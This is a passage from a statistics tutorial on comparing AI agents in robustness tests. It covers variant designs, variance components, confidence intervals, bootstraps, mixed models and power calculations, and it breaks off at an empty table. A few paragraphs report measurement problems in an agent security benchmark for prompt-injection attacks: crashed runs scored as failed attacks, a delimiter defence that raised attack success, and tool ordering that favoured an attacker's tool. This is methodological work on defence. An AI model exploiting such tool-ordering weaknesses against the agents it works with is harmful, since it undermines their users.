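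The two designs differ in how many variants they sample. The full invented example has 50 tasks and 12 variants per task. In the crossed design that makes 12 variants in all, and in the nested design it makes 600. Let s_V be the standard deviation of B's gain that comes from the variant itself, and s_TV the part that is peculiar to one combination of task and variant. These contribute the following variance to the average gain:

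- crossed: s_V²/12 + s_TV²/600
- nested: (s_V² + s_TV²)/600

If s_V is 20 points, as in the earlier calculation for variants in general, the first term gives a standard error of 5.8 points in the crossed design and 0.8 points in the nested design.

The nested figure assumes 600 independent draws from the population of variants. If one person writes all 600 in an afternoon, or one language model generates them from the same prompt, they will resemble each other and the true figure will be larger. Someone also has to check 600 variants instead of 12. The nested design cannot show that a particular variant is harmful, because each variant appears with only one task, so a failure could be due to the task. A common compromise is to cross the variant types with the tasks and make the details task-specific. For example, every task gets a longer contact list, but each list is different.

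### How DigiWorld builds and checks its configurations

DigiWorld uses both designs. It has 15 purpose-built Android apps, such as banking, email and parking, and 387 scenarios. Each scenario is a task template, like "send an amount to a recipient", and filling in the blanks gives over 4,300 specific tasks. Each app also has about ten sets of stored data, ten themes and ten starting screens. These are shared across the app's scenarios, while the amounts and recipients belong to a single scenario. Combining the tasks with these app settings and removing invalid combinations leaves over 3.2 million configurations, or more than 8,000 per scenario.

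Nobody can inspect 3.2 million configurations by hand, so D'Oro and colleagues run three kinds of automatic check before any agent starts.

**Coherence.** Some tasks need extra records, such as a message that the agent has to find. A program fills in the placeholders in the templates for these records, using data already in the app. A task about a room in the smart-home app therefore refers to a room that exists. For payments, the program fills one placeholder with an amount below the wallet balance.

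A program checks whether each task is feasible with each set of stored data and keeps the compatible pairs. It can require a sufficient balance, a minimum number of records, or space for a new one, such as fewer than three saved addresses when the task is to add an address. It also derives requirements from the placeholders in task templates. If a template has a placeholder for a room, the data must contain at least one room.

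**Already solved.** To find tasks that are complete at the start, the program runs the success check on the starting state.

It also helps to generate the instruction and the success check from the same values. In the example program that accompanies the talk by D'Oro and colleagues, one amount and one recipient determine both, so the instruction can't be to send $25 when the check requires $50.

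The three checks work on the app's data. The feasibility check covers pairs of a task and a set of stored data, but not the theme or starting screen, so a theme that makes a label illegible would pass. For a small grid like the developer's, a person can catch such problems by trying a few tasks under each variant, as in the app-swapping test.

### Broken variants and failed runs

A broken variant produces the same score as a weak agent, so the two cannot be told apart by success rate alone. D'Oro and colleagues found an example in MobileWorld, another phone benchmark. Eight shopping tasks failed in every run of every model with the message "No callback data found", which indicated a fault in the app.

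This kind of breakage distorts both versions of the developer's claim. Suppose A succeeds 60% of the time on every task and B succeeds 70% of the time, and a variant makes 5 of the 50 tasks impossible but changes nothing else. A's score falls to 54% and B's to 63%. B's lead shrinks from 10 points to 9 because the agents tie on every impossible task. B's score also drops by 7 points while A's drops by 6, so the better agent looks less robust.

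In security tests, failed runs can instead make the agent look more secure than it is. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) examines Agent Security Bench, which measures how often attacks on an agent succeed and counts a crashed run as a failed attack. In four runs, all 400 requests were incompatible with the models' input format, so none reached a model, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%. Bounite and Iklassov add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that measured nothing.

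The third verdict changed one of their conclusions. A defence that puts delimiters around the user's task caused 64 to 71 of one agent's 400 requests to fail. Under the original scoring, the defence looked harmless because attacks succeeded 30.0% of the time with it and 30.5% without it. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the attack success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

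Leaving out inconclusive runs can bias the results, because the tasks that crash may be the difficult ones. The developer should write down in advance what counts as inconclusive, and report the number of inconclusive runs for each agent and variant. For example, a run is inconclusive if the phone emulator crashes, but it is a failure if the agent runs out of steps.

### The harness and other conditions of the test

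Agents A and B are supposed to differ only in their training. Any other difference between their runs could also explain a gap in their scores, and the harness is often the largest such difference. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 100 software bugs, twice each. The simplest harness had no retries or checks. The second condensed the information the model saw and retried failed tool calls, and the third also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance between harnesses was on average 7.8 times the variance between models.

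That ratio depends heavily on what Zhang and colleagues chose to compare. They picked models with similar leaderboard scores and harnesses that differed by design, and they say the figure isn't universal. They report that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one rollout in 200, so chance could easily have produced them. The large effect of the harness is more convincing, because all three models improved with each step up in harness.

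If B's harness retries failed tool calls and A's doesn't, B will withstand variants with unreliable tools regardless of how it was trained. The simplest fix is to run both models in the same harness. If the new harness is part of the product, the developer can treat the harness as another factor and run both models in both harnesses. Zhang and colleagues recommend this 2 × 2 grid as the smallest valid design, with the task order, execution environment, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules all held constant.

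The developer can't hold some conditions constant for a whole test, because servers slow down and companies update the models behind their services. Blocking deals with this by grouping runs made under similar conditions and comparing the agents within each group. Here, both agents attempt the same task under the same variant back to back, and those runs form a block.

| Condition | What the developer does |
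|---|---|
| Harness, tools, step limit | Uses the same for both agents |
| Model version | Fixes and records one version of each agent |
| Server or machine | Uses the same one for both runs in a block |
| Time of day | Makes both runs in a block back to back |
| Order within a block | Decides at random which agent goes first |
| Order of the blocks | Shuffles tasks and variants |
| Random seeds | Draws one for each block and uses it for both agents |

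Running all of A on Monday and all of B on Friday would instead count the effects of any changes during the week as part of B's gain. Even the server can affect results. Bounite and Iklassov ran the same model with identical settings on two server instances and got different outcomes in 116 of 397 cases. They suspect small rounding differences, which can change one word and so alter everything the agent does afterwards.

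### Random seeds and running an agent against itself

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, so reusing the seed repeats them. Fixing one seed for a whole test makes it repeatable, but the result may be peculiar to that seed. Bounite and Iklassov traced an example in Agent Security Bench to the order of each agent's list of tools. The benchmark is written in Python, which stores certain collections in an order that depends on a seed, and it kept the tools in such a collection. The seed therefore determined whether the agent saw the attacker's tool first or last. Repeating a run with the same seed on the same server reproduced every outcome, but a new seed changed up to 17% of one agent's outcomes. That agent's overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out.

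Using a fixed order instead of a random one doesn't solve the problem. When Bounite and Iklassov sorted the tools by name, the attacker's tool always came first because its name began with a capital letter. With this order, the attack success rate against one agent was 18.8 points higher than with the reverse order.

The seeds also provide a negative control, which is a comparison in which the true difference is known to be zero. If the developer runs the same agent twice and changes only the seed, any gap between the two scores is noise. Bounite and Iklassov used such runs to test whether the noise was as small as standard formulas predict. If an agent succeeds on a case with probability p, two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single outcome. If the cases vary independently, the variance of the overall rate is therefore

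(share of cases on which two runs disagree) / (2 × number of cases).

For one agent, two runs under different orderings disagreed on 13.6% of 400 cases, which predicts a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

With one global seed per run, the actual variance, averaged over seven agents, was 1.7 times the prediction. Simulated independent cases produced a ratio that high only 1.6% of the time. The cases did not vary independently because the seed reordered every tool list at once. For this source of noise, 400 cases carried about as much information as 235 independent ones. Bounite and Iklassov then gave each case its own ordering, computed from a secret key and the case's content, and the ratio fell to 0.9 on the three of the seven agents they tested this way. Those three had a ratio of about 2 under global seeds, so the choice of agents doesn't explain the improvement. These ratios are rough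 because they come from four to six seeds per agent.

This is why the table above gives each block its own seed. Using that seed for both agents also pairs their results. Bounite and Iklassov ran an agent with a defence under six keys and without it under six others, and the defence appeared to lower attack success by 3.2 points. But the undefended agent happened to be 1.6 points more vulnerable under the first six keys than under the other six. When both versions used the first six keys, the reduction was 4.8 points. A later test, planned in advance and using eight new keys, also found a reduction of 4.8 points.

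In the invented example, the developer would run agent A's 600 rollouts again with fresh seeds, label the copy "B" and apply the primary test. If B's real runs took place on another day or another server, the copy's should too, or the control will miss that source of noise. A large gap between A and its copy means that something other than the agent is affecting the scores. A small gap is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If the true variance were 1.7 times the assumed one, a test at the 5% level would find a false difference only about 13% of the time, so a single control would usually miss the problem. Bounite and Iklassov found significant differences in 3 of 52 such comparisons under global seeds, close to the expected 5%, even though their variance check had exposed a problem. The variance check is more sensitive because it uses the size of every gap, not just whether each gap was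 significant. Neither check can reveal a broken variant, since both copies of A would fail on it in the same way.

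## Measuring the noise and computing intervals

Running an agent against itself measures a test's total noise but doesn't identify the sources. A pilot study can estimate the noise from each source if it repeats several tasks under several variants. These estimates show where extra rollouts would help most and help in choosing a method for computing the confidence interval.

### Splitting the noise with a pilot study

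Let Y be 1 if a rollout passes and 0 if it fails. For rollout r of task t under variant v, the usual model is

Y(t, v, r) = μ + a(t) + b(v) + c(t, v) + e(t, v, r).

Here μ is the average success rate, a(t) is how much easier or harder task t is than average, and b(v) is the same for variant v. The interaction c(t, v) is the extra help or harm from that particular combination, and e is the agent's own randomness. The variances of these four terms, σ_T², σ_V², σ_TV² and σ_E², are the variance components. If tasks and variants are both random, the average score over T tasks, V variants and R rollouts per combination has variance

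σ_T²/T + σ_V²/V + σ_TV²/(TV) + σ_E²/(TVR).

More rollouts of the same combinations reduce only the last term. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives the same result for a single condition, where only the task and rollout terms remain.

Suppose a pilot runs agent A on three tasks under three variants, five times each. The table shows the number of passes out of five.

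| Task | Dark theme | New starting screen | Larger text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 5 | 5 | 2 | 80% |
| Alarm | 5 | 2 | 2 | 60% |
| Email | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| Average | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The developer can work out the components by hand, starting with the rollouts.

1. **Rollouts.** A combination with 2 passes out of 5 has a sample variance of 0.4 × 0.6 × 5/4 = 0.30, and one with 5 out of 5 has a variance of zero. The average over the nine combinations is 0.20, which is the estimate of σ_E².
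2. **Interaction.** If the effects of tasks and variants simply added up, each entry would equal its task average plus its variant average minus the overall average. Payment with the new starting screen would then be at 80 + 60 − 60 = 80%, but it is at 100%. Six of the nine entries miss by 20 points, so the squared misses sum to 6 × 0.04 = 0.24. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives 0.06. Rollout noise explains 0.20/5 = 0.04 of that, which leaves 0.02 for σ_TV².
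3. **Tasks.** The task averages of 80%, 60% and 40% have a variance of 0.04. Noise in the individual combinations contributes 0.06/3 = 0.02, which leaves 0.02 for σ_T².
4. **Variants.** The variant averages have the same spread, so σ_V² is also 0.02.

A variance of 0.02 is a standard deviation of about 14 points. The raw task averages have a standard deviation of 20 points, so a developer who skipped the subtraction would overestimate how much the tasks differ.

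With these components, agent A's average over 50 tasks and 12 variants, with one rollout each, has a standard error of 4.9 points. Running everything twice, for a total of 1,200 rollouts, would reduce it only to 4.8 points. Using the same 1,200 rollouts to test 24 variants once each would reduce it to 3.8 points.

To compare B with A, the developer follows the same steps with B's gain in place of A's pass rate. The rollout variance is then the sum of the two agents' rollout variances. The other components may be much smaller than for either agent alone, because difficulty common to both agents cancels when one pass rate is subtracted from the other.

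Three variants are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to give a useful estimate. If the variant averages are roughly normal, their true standard deviation could be from half to six times the observed one. With 12 variants, the range is still 0.7 to 1.7 times. The subtraction can also give a negative variance, which the developer would normally record as zero. A negative value means only that the component was too small for the pilot to detect.

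With one rollout per combination, the developer can't do step 1 or separate the interaction from the agent's own randomness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, ran into this problem with public leaderboards, which rarely repeat a run. The developer can still compute an interval for the average, because when R is 1 the last two terms of the formula have the same divisor and only their sum matters. But the developer can't tell whether repeating rollouts would help.

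### What repeated runs of real agents show

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured rollout noise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that agents have to resolve. They tested three models in two harnesses, each at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Each of these 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an improvement of two or three points in a single run could easily be luck.

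Results still varied between runs at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next word and so produce repeatable output. Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% in one harness. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to effects such as rounding differences in the software that runs the model. They show two runs at temperature 0 in which the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then differed slightly in phrasing. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

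All ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so the study's results and its table of how many runs a comparison needs account only for rollout noise. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the missing variance between tasks. The model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in the simpler harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Each run averages 500 outcomes, so the rollout variance for a typical task is about 500 × 0.011² = 0.06. A single pass-or-fail outcome at 63.5% has a total variance of 0.635 × 0.365 = 0.23, which leaves about 0.17 for differences between tasks.

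For these 500 tasks alone, averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from 1.1 points to about 0.35. If the tasks are a sample of software issues in general, it falls only from 2.2 points to 1.9.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) went further in removing randomness on the desktop benchmark OSWorld, setting the temperature to 0 and using software whose results don't depend on how the server groups requests. Even so, one model, OpenCUA, passed 25.9% of tasks in an average run but only 18.0% in all three. The two figures would be equal if every run had the same results. The remaining variation presumably comes from the environment, such as windows loading at different speeds.

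These settings also changed how well the agents performed. Compared with ordinary sampling, the share of tasks passed in all three runs rose for two models and fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. A developer who sets the temperature to 0 to reduce noise will still have some, and may also be testing a different agent from the one users will get.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compared three runs of each task in an unchanged environment with three runs of which two had cosmetic changes to the environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 61.2% of tasks in all three runs when the environment was unchanged and 55.7% with the cosmetic changes. Its average success rate also fell, from 70.2% to 67.5%, so part of the loss came from harder conditions rather than greater variability. GPT-5 showed a similar decline that was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5 hardly changed. Two altered environments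 are too few to establish how much cosmetic changes matter in general.

The balance between the components varies across tests, so a developer can't safely reuse estimates of them from another benchmark. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes this balance with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. An agent that always passes the same 60% of tasks has a correlation of 1, while one that passes each task 60% of the time has a correlation of 0. For Devstral-2, the estimates above give about 0.74. In a test of voice agents, *EVA-Bench* (2026) found more variance between repeated trials than between scenarios on all nine of its measures.

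### An interval for one cell

For a single score, the most familiar interval is the Wald interval. If an agent passes a share p̂ of n rollouts, it is

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the agent passes every rollout or none, the square root is zero and so is the width of the interval. Three passes in three attempts would give an interval from 100% to 100%, which would mean that the agent never fails.

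The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It contains every true rate p for which the observed rate lies within z standard errors of p. Solving for p gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For three passes in three attempts, p̂ is 1, n is 3 and z² is 3.84. The centre of the interval is (1 + 0.640)/(1 + 1.280) = 0.719. The half-width is 1.96 × √(0 + 0.107)/2.280 = 0.281. The interval therefore runs from 44% to 100%, which is wide because three attempts provide little evidence.

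With three rollouts, the Wald interval contains the true rate at most 75% of the time, because it has no width when all three rollouts agree. D'Oro and colleagues simulated success rates based on their DigiWorld results and found coverage of 25% for the Wald interval and about 95% for the Wilson interval. The 95% is an average over many true rates. With three rollouts, the Wilson interval's coverage ranges from 83% to 100%, depending on the true rate.

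The difference matters less in the developer's cells of 50 rollouts, except at the extremes. With 30 passes, the Wald interval runs from 46% to 74% and the Wilson interval from 46% to 72%. With 50 passes, the Wald interval again has no width, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

Both formulas assume independent rollouts. This is reasonable for 50 tasks with one rollout each, if the tasks represent a wider population. If the claim covers only those 50 tasks, the interval is usually too wide, because the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. If the developer runs each task five times and enters n = 250, the interval is too narrow for a claim about tasks in general, because there are still only 50 tasks. For the same reason, neither formula suits the average over the whole grid.

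### The hierarchical bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new data sets from the observed one and checking how much the result changes. The draws are made with replacement, so some items appear twice and others not at all. A hierarchical bootstrap does this at each level of the data. For DigiWorld, with its 15 apps, D'Oro and colleagues use these steps:

1. Within each app, draw as many scenarios (task templates) as the app has.
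2. For each scenario drawn, draw from the tested settings of each factor, such as the theme and the stored data.
3. For each resulting configuration, draw as many rollouts as it had.
4. Average the outcomes within each app, and then average the 15 apps.
5. Repeat these steps 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

To check the method, they simulated 200 tests with known true success rates. Each test had 15 apps, 8 scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and 3 rollouts per configuration. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true success rate.

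| Levels resampled | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | 17% |
| Rollouts and configurations | 56% |
| Rollouts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

The difficulty of the simulated scenarios had a standard deviation of 25 points. With 120 scenarios, the choice of scenarios alone gives the overall score a standard error of about 2.3 points. Random variation across the 9,720 rollouts contributes only about half a point, so an interval based on rollouts alone is far too narrow.

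The 95% figure depends on the simulation's settings. In another simulation by D'Oro and colleagues, where scenarios differed by only 8 points, the full bootstrap's intervals always contained the true value. They were five times as wide as intervals from rollouts alone, which contained it 60% of the time. A 95% interval that always contains the true value is too wide, which reduces power. The intervals are too wide partly because the full bootstrap counts rollout noise twice. The scenario averages already contain that noise, so drawing scenarios includes it once and drawing rollouts adds it again.

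The simulation also assumed that configurations of the same scenario differ by only 5 points. D'Oro and colleagues present this figure as the observed spread corrected for rollout noise, but it is better read as an assumption than as a measurement. The observed spread was 19 points, and they expected 28 from rollout noise alone, so the usual correction of subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance would give a negative result.

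The procedure does not resample the 15 apps, so the interval covers new scenarios and configurations in those apps but does not extend to other apps.

Shared variants are a more serious problem for the developer. Step 2 draws themes separately for each scenario. If one theme hurts every scenario in an app, these separate draws largely cancel out, and the interval misses most of the uncertainty about new themes. The simulation's published settings include noise for scenarios and configurations but no noise shared by all scenarios under one theme, so the 95% coverage is not evidence about this case.

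The bootstrap can instead draw the variants once and apply them to every task drawn. This respects the crossed design but overstates the standard error, because it counts the noise in individual combinations of task and variant about three times, in the task averages, the variant averages and the residuals. In the full invented example, where B's gain varies across variants with a standard deviation of 20 points, this bootstrap would give a standard error of about 7.2 points, compared with the correct value of about 6.4.

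If there are few variants, the error goes the other way and the interval is too narrow. With three variants, a bootstrap that resamples only variants has a 1 in 27 chance, or 3.7%, of drawing the lowest gain all three times, and the same chance for the highest. Both chances exceed the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest observed gain to the highest. If the gains are distributed symmetrically, all three fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. With 12 variants and roughly normal gains, coverage is about 91%.

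For a complete grid, the developer can avoid resampling altogether. Let s_T² be the variance of B's gain across the task averages, s_V² the variance across the variant averages, and s_TV² the leftover variance, calculated as in step 2 of the pilot but without removing rollout noise. The squared standard error of the average gain is

s_T²/T + s_V²/V − s_TV²/(TV).

The last term removes noise that the first two both contain. When variation between variants dominates, the multiplier should come from the t distribution with V − 1 degrees of freedom to account for the small number of variants. For 12 variants, it is 2.20 instead of 1.96. In the example, the interval for B's gain is then 10 ± 14 points, or −4 to 24. The crossed bootstrap would give almost the same interval because its two errors cancel here, but they may not cancel in other designs.

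Whichever method the developer uses, the interval should be for the difference between the agents, because the agents' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, especially if both agents attempted the same tasks. D'Oro and colleagues instead conclude from broadly overlapping intervals that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro don't differ meaningfully on DigiWorld.

### Mixed-effects and Bayesian models

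A mixed-effects model estimates the agents' difference and the variance components together. For pass-or-fail outcomes, the usual form describes the log-odds of success. In the notation of the statistics language R, the developer's model could be

`pass ~ agent + (1 + agent | task) + (1 + agent | variant) + (1 | task:variant)`

The first term is B's average advantage. The next two allow difficulty and B's advantage to differ between tasks and between variants. The last allows some task-variant combinations to be unusually hard for both agents. Unlike the formula for a complete grid, the model can handle missing runs. It also keeps predicted success rates between 0% and 100%.

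The terms that let B's advantage vary are easy to leave out. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses this kind of model to compare chatbot answers under different conditions, and describes a random intercept for each prompt. A random intercept alone lets prompts differ in difficulty, as the cats differ in appetite in Barr and colleagues' example, but it doesn't let the effect of the condition differ from prompt to prompt.

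The model's estimate of B's advantage is in log-odds, but the developer planned to report percentage points. To convert it, the developer uses the fitted model to predict both agents' success rates over the population of tasks and variants, averages each agent's rates, and takes the difference.

Official guidance now recommends considering mixed models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, they tested 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks. For the wider population, mixed models gave similar scores to simple averaging but narrower intervals. NIST also warns in the summary that mixed models rely on more assumptions than averaging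 does. The developer may benefit less from mixed models than this study did, because two agents provide far less information about each question's difficulty than 22 models.

A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same structure but adds a prior for each component, which specifies how plausible different values are before the data come in. This is most useful when there are few variants. The three-variant pilot couldn't rule out a standard deviation six times the observed one, but a prior can make a value that large very unlikely. But the interval then depends partly on the prior, so the developer should fix the prior in advance and repeat the analysis with a wider one. The UK's AI Security Institute has published HiBayES, a framework for such models, and argues that conventional methods don't measure uncertainty at every level of nested test data and can therefore lead testers to over- or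 underestimate what a model can do.

Hardy and colleagues applied a Bayesian model to 30,859 rollouts from 22 agent benchmarks. They gave each ranking a reliability score between 0 and 1, where 1 means noise plays no part. Rankings of specific model-harness combinations scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of models regardless of harness scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the lower scores by at most about 0.10, because most of the nine benchmarks in the main dataset had only two harnesses and the rest had three. By the same logic, adding thousands of tasks to a robustness test can't make up for having only a few variants. Hardy and colleagues also caution that priors can produce an estimate when the data contain little information, but can't supply the missing information.

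The direct formula is enough for the main result from the developer's complete grid of 50 tasks and 12 variants, and a mixed model is a useful check. Other situations need different methods.

| Situation | Suitable method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| One cell with one rollout per task | Wilson interval | Repeats of a task aren't new tasks |
| Complete grid, result in percentage points | Direct formula with t multiplier | Needs every combination |
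| Many tasks, each with its own variants | Bootstrap that draws whole tasks | Unreliable with few tasks |
| Missing runs, or scores near 0% or 100% | Logistic mixed model | B's advantage must be free to vary |
| Only a handful of variants | Bayesian hierarchical model | Result depends on the prior |

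## Calculating how many variants, tasks and rollouts are needed

The developer decided in advance that a gain of less than five points wouldn't justify replacing agent A. Before paying for the full test, they can calculate whether it is large enough to detect a five-point gain. To do this, they need the numbers of tasks, variants and rollouts, and the variance components of B's gain, which they can estimate from a pilot study. With plausible components, the base design of 50 tasks, 12 variants and one rollout each can reliably detect only gains of about 11 points or more, so it would usually miss a true gain of five.

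### The variance of B's average gain

Both agents attempt every task under every variant, so each rollout by A has a matching rollout by B. The difference between the two results is 1 if only B passes, −1 if only A passes, and 0 otherwise. For rollout r of task t under variant v, the model is

D(t, v, r) = δ + a(t) + b(v) + c(t, v) + e(t, v, r).

Here δ is B's true average gain. The other terms are defined as in the pilot's model, but they describe B's gain instead of one agent's success rate, and e includes the randomness of both agents.

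The estimate of δ is the average of all T × V × R differences. Each term averages out according to how many independent values it has. The task term a(t) appears in V × R differences for every task, but it has only T independent values, so its average has variance s²(task)/T. The variant term has V independent values, the combination term has TV, and the rollout term has TVR. Because the four terms are independent, their variances add:

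Var = s²(variant)/V + s²(task)/T + s²(task×variant)/(TV) + s²(rollout)/(TVR).

The square root of this sum is the standard error of the average gain.

Suppose the pilot gives the standard deviations in the table below. The last column shows how much each source contributes to the variance in the base design.

| Source | Standard deviation of B's gain | Divisor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | 0.05 | 12 | 0.00021 |
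| Task | 0.15 | 50 | 0.00045 |
| Task × variant | 0.20 | 600 | 0.00007 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 600 | 0.00083 |
| Total | | | 0.00156 |

The standard error is √0.00156, or 3.9 points. More than half of the variance comes from the rollouts.

The value of 0.71 is deliberately cautious. A pass-or-fail result has a variance of at most 0.25, which occurs at a success rate of 50%. The difference between two results therefore has a rollout variance of at most 0.50, and √0.50 is about 0.71. In the three-task pilot, agent A's rollout variance was 0.20. If agent B's were the same, the variance of the difference would be 0.40.

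The standard deviation across variants is five points here, compared with 20 in the earlier calculations, which illustrated a gain that depends heavily on the variant. The value for a real test has to come from a pilot, and it can completely change which design is best.

### Why 2.8 standard errors

A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a gain when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate will fall short of that threshold about half the time, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, four estimates in five have to clear the threshold. Four-fifths of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, so the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

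(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error.

For 90% power, the multiplier is 3.24. Correcting for many separate tests also raises it.

The smallest difference the base design can reliably detect is 11.1 points, which is 2.8 times the standard error of 3.9. It would fall to 10.4 points if the rollout variance were 0.40 instead of 0.50. A true gain of five points is about 1.3 standard errors in the base design, so the developer would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting it.

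The multiplier of 2.8 assumes that the developer knows the standard error, but the developer has to estimate it from the same data. With few variants or tasks the estimate is rough, so the multiplier should come from the t distribution, which makes it larger. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, use Satterthwaite's method to approximate the degrees of freedom when several components contribute to the standard error. For the base design, this method gives about 16 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 3.0, which raises the minimum detectable effect from 11.1 points to 11.8.

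### Spending four times as many rollouts

Suppose the developer can run 2,400 rollouts per agent instead of 600. The table compares four ways to allocate them. The last column shows how the results change if the standard deviation across variants is 20 points instead of five.

| Tasks | Variants | Rollouts per combination | Rollouts per agent | Minimum detectable effect (2.8 rule) | With the t distribution | 2.8 rule, 20 points across variants |
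|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 1 | 600 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 19.2 |
| 50 | 12 | 4 | 2,400 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 17.8 |
| 50 | 48 | 1 | 2,400 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| 200 | 12 | 1 | 2,400 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 17.0 |
| 600 | 4 | 1 | 2,400 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 28.4 |

All the larger designs cut the rollout term to a quarter, because it is divided by the total number of rollouts. Running four rollouts per combination reduces only this term. Using 48 variants also reduces the variant and combination terms, while using 200 tasks also reduces the task and combination terms. In this example, tasks contribute about twice as much variance as variants, so adding new tasks helps more. If B's gain varies by 20 points across variants, adding new variants helps far more than any other option in the table.

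For a fixed number of rollouts, running each task-variant combination once gives the smallest variance, provided that adding tasks and variants requires no resources beyond the rollouts. Unlimited rollouts on the original 50 tasks and 12 variants could not bring the minimum detectable effect below 7.5 points, whereas the design with 200 tasks achieves a smaller minimum detectable effect with 2,400 rollouts.

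To detect the five-point gain that matters, the developer needs a standard error of 5/2.8, or 1.8 points. With 12 variants, this takes 611 tasks and 7,332 rollouts per agent. It is cheaper to add variants as well. The most efficient grid has numbers of tasks and variants in proportion to their variance components:

T/V = s²(task)/s²(variant) = 0.0225/0.0025 = 9.

With 210 tasks and 24 variants, close to that ratio, the developer can detect a five-point gain using 5,040 rollouts per agent. That is still more than eight times the original budget. A developer who can't run that many should say in the plan that the test is only large enough to detect gains of about 11 points or more, and shouldn't treat a nonsignificant result as evidence that B is no better.

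### The ceiling set by a few variants

The last row of the table shows what happens when a developer writes four variants and puts all the remaining effort into tasks. With an unlimited number of tasks, every term with T in its divisor disappears, which leaves

2.8 × s(variant)/√V = 2.8 × 0.05/√4 = 7 points.

Even that is optimistic, because four variants provide only three degrees of freedom for estimating how much the gain varies between them. This raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 4.25, so the smallest detectable gain is roughly 10.6 points with infinitely many tasks and 12.2 points with 600. The developer would have run four times as many rollouts as in the base design and ended up with slightly less power.

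Psychology experiments have the same ceiling on power when a sample of people responds to a sample of words or pictures. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014) show in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* that adding participants typically raises power only to a maximum well short of 100%. This maximum depends on the stimuli and can be low. In the developer's test, tasks correspond to participants, variants to stimuli and the two agents to experimental conditions. With four variants and unlimited tasks, the power to detect a true gain of five points would be about 52% by the normal approximation and less than 30% with the t distribution.

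*Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) found that 90 items and 45 participants gave more than 80% power for one effect in an online experiment on language production. With 40 items, the experiment would have needed at least 55 to 60 participants to reach 80%. With 20 items, power was below 60% even with 96 participants.

Judd and colleagues suggest that researchers may mistakenly think power depends mainly on the number of participants. They cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets, their term for the stimuli. When the two samples have similar variance components, adding to the smaller one usually raises power more. For example, adding 10 to a sample of 10 raises power much more than adding 10 to a sample of 300.

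Their paper comes with a web application that calculates power for many such designs. A developer who uses it needs to check the scale of the inputs, because the paper's model codes the two conditions as +1 and −1, which makes the effect of condition half the difference between them. A standard deviation of 15 points in B's gain across tasks would therefore be 7.5 points on the model's scale.

Making the variants more alike also raises the ceiling, because it reduces s(variant). Judd and colleagues describe the equivalent in studies of face perception, where researchers edit out facial hair and other distinguishing features. However, more similar variants support a narrower claim, as with a test that uses only colour themes.

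### How the formula changes with the design and the claim

The formula above is for shared variants, with a claim that extends to new tasks and new variants. If the variants are task-specific, there are TV of them instead of V, so the first and third terms combine:

Var = s²(task)/T + [s²(variant) + s²(task×variant)]/(TV) + s²(rollout)/(TVR).

If the variants are shared but the claim covers only the 12 tested, the variant term disappears. The combination term remains because a different sample of tasks would interact differently with the same variants. If the claim also covers only these 50 tasks, only the rollout term remains.

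| Variants and claim | Minimum detectable effect, 1 rollout each | With 4 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|
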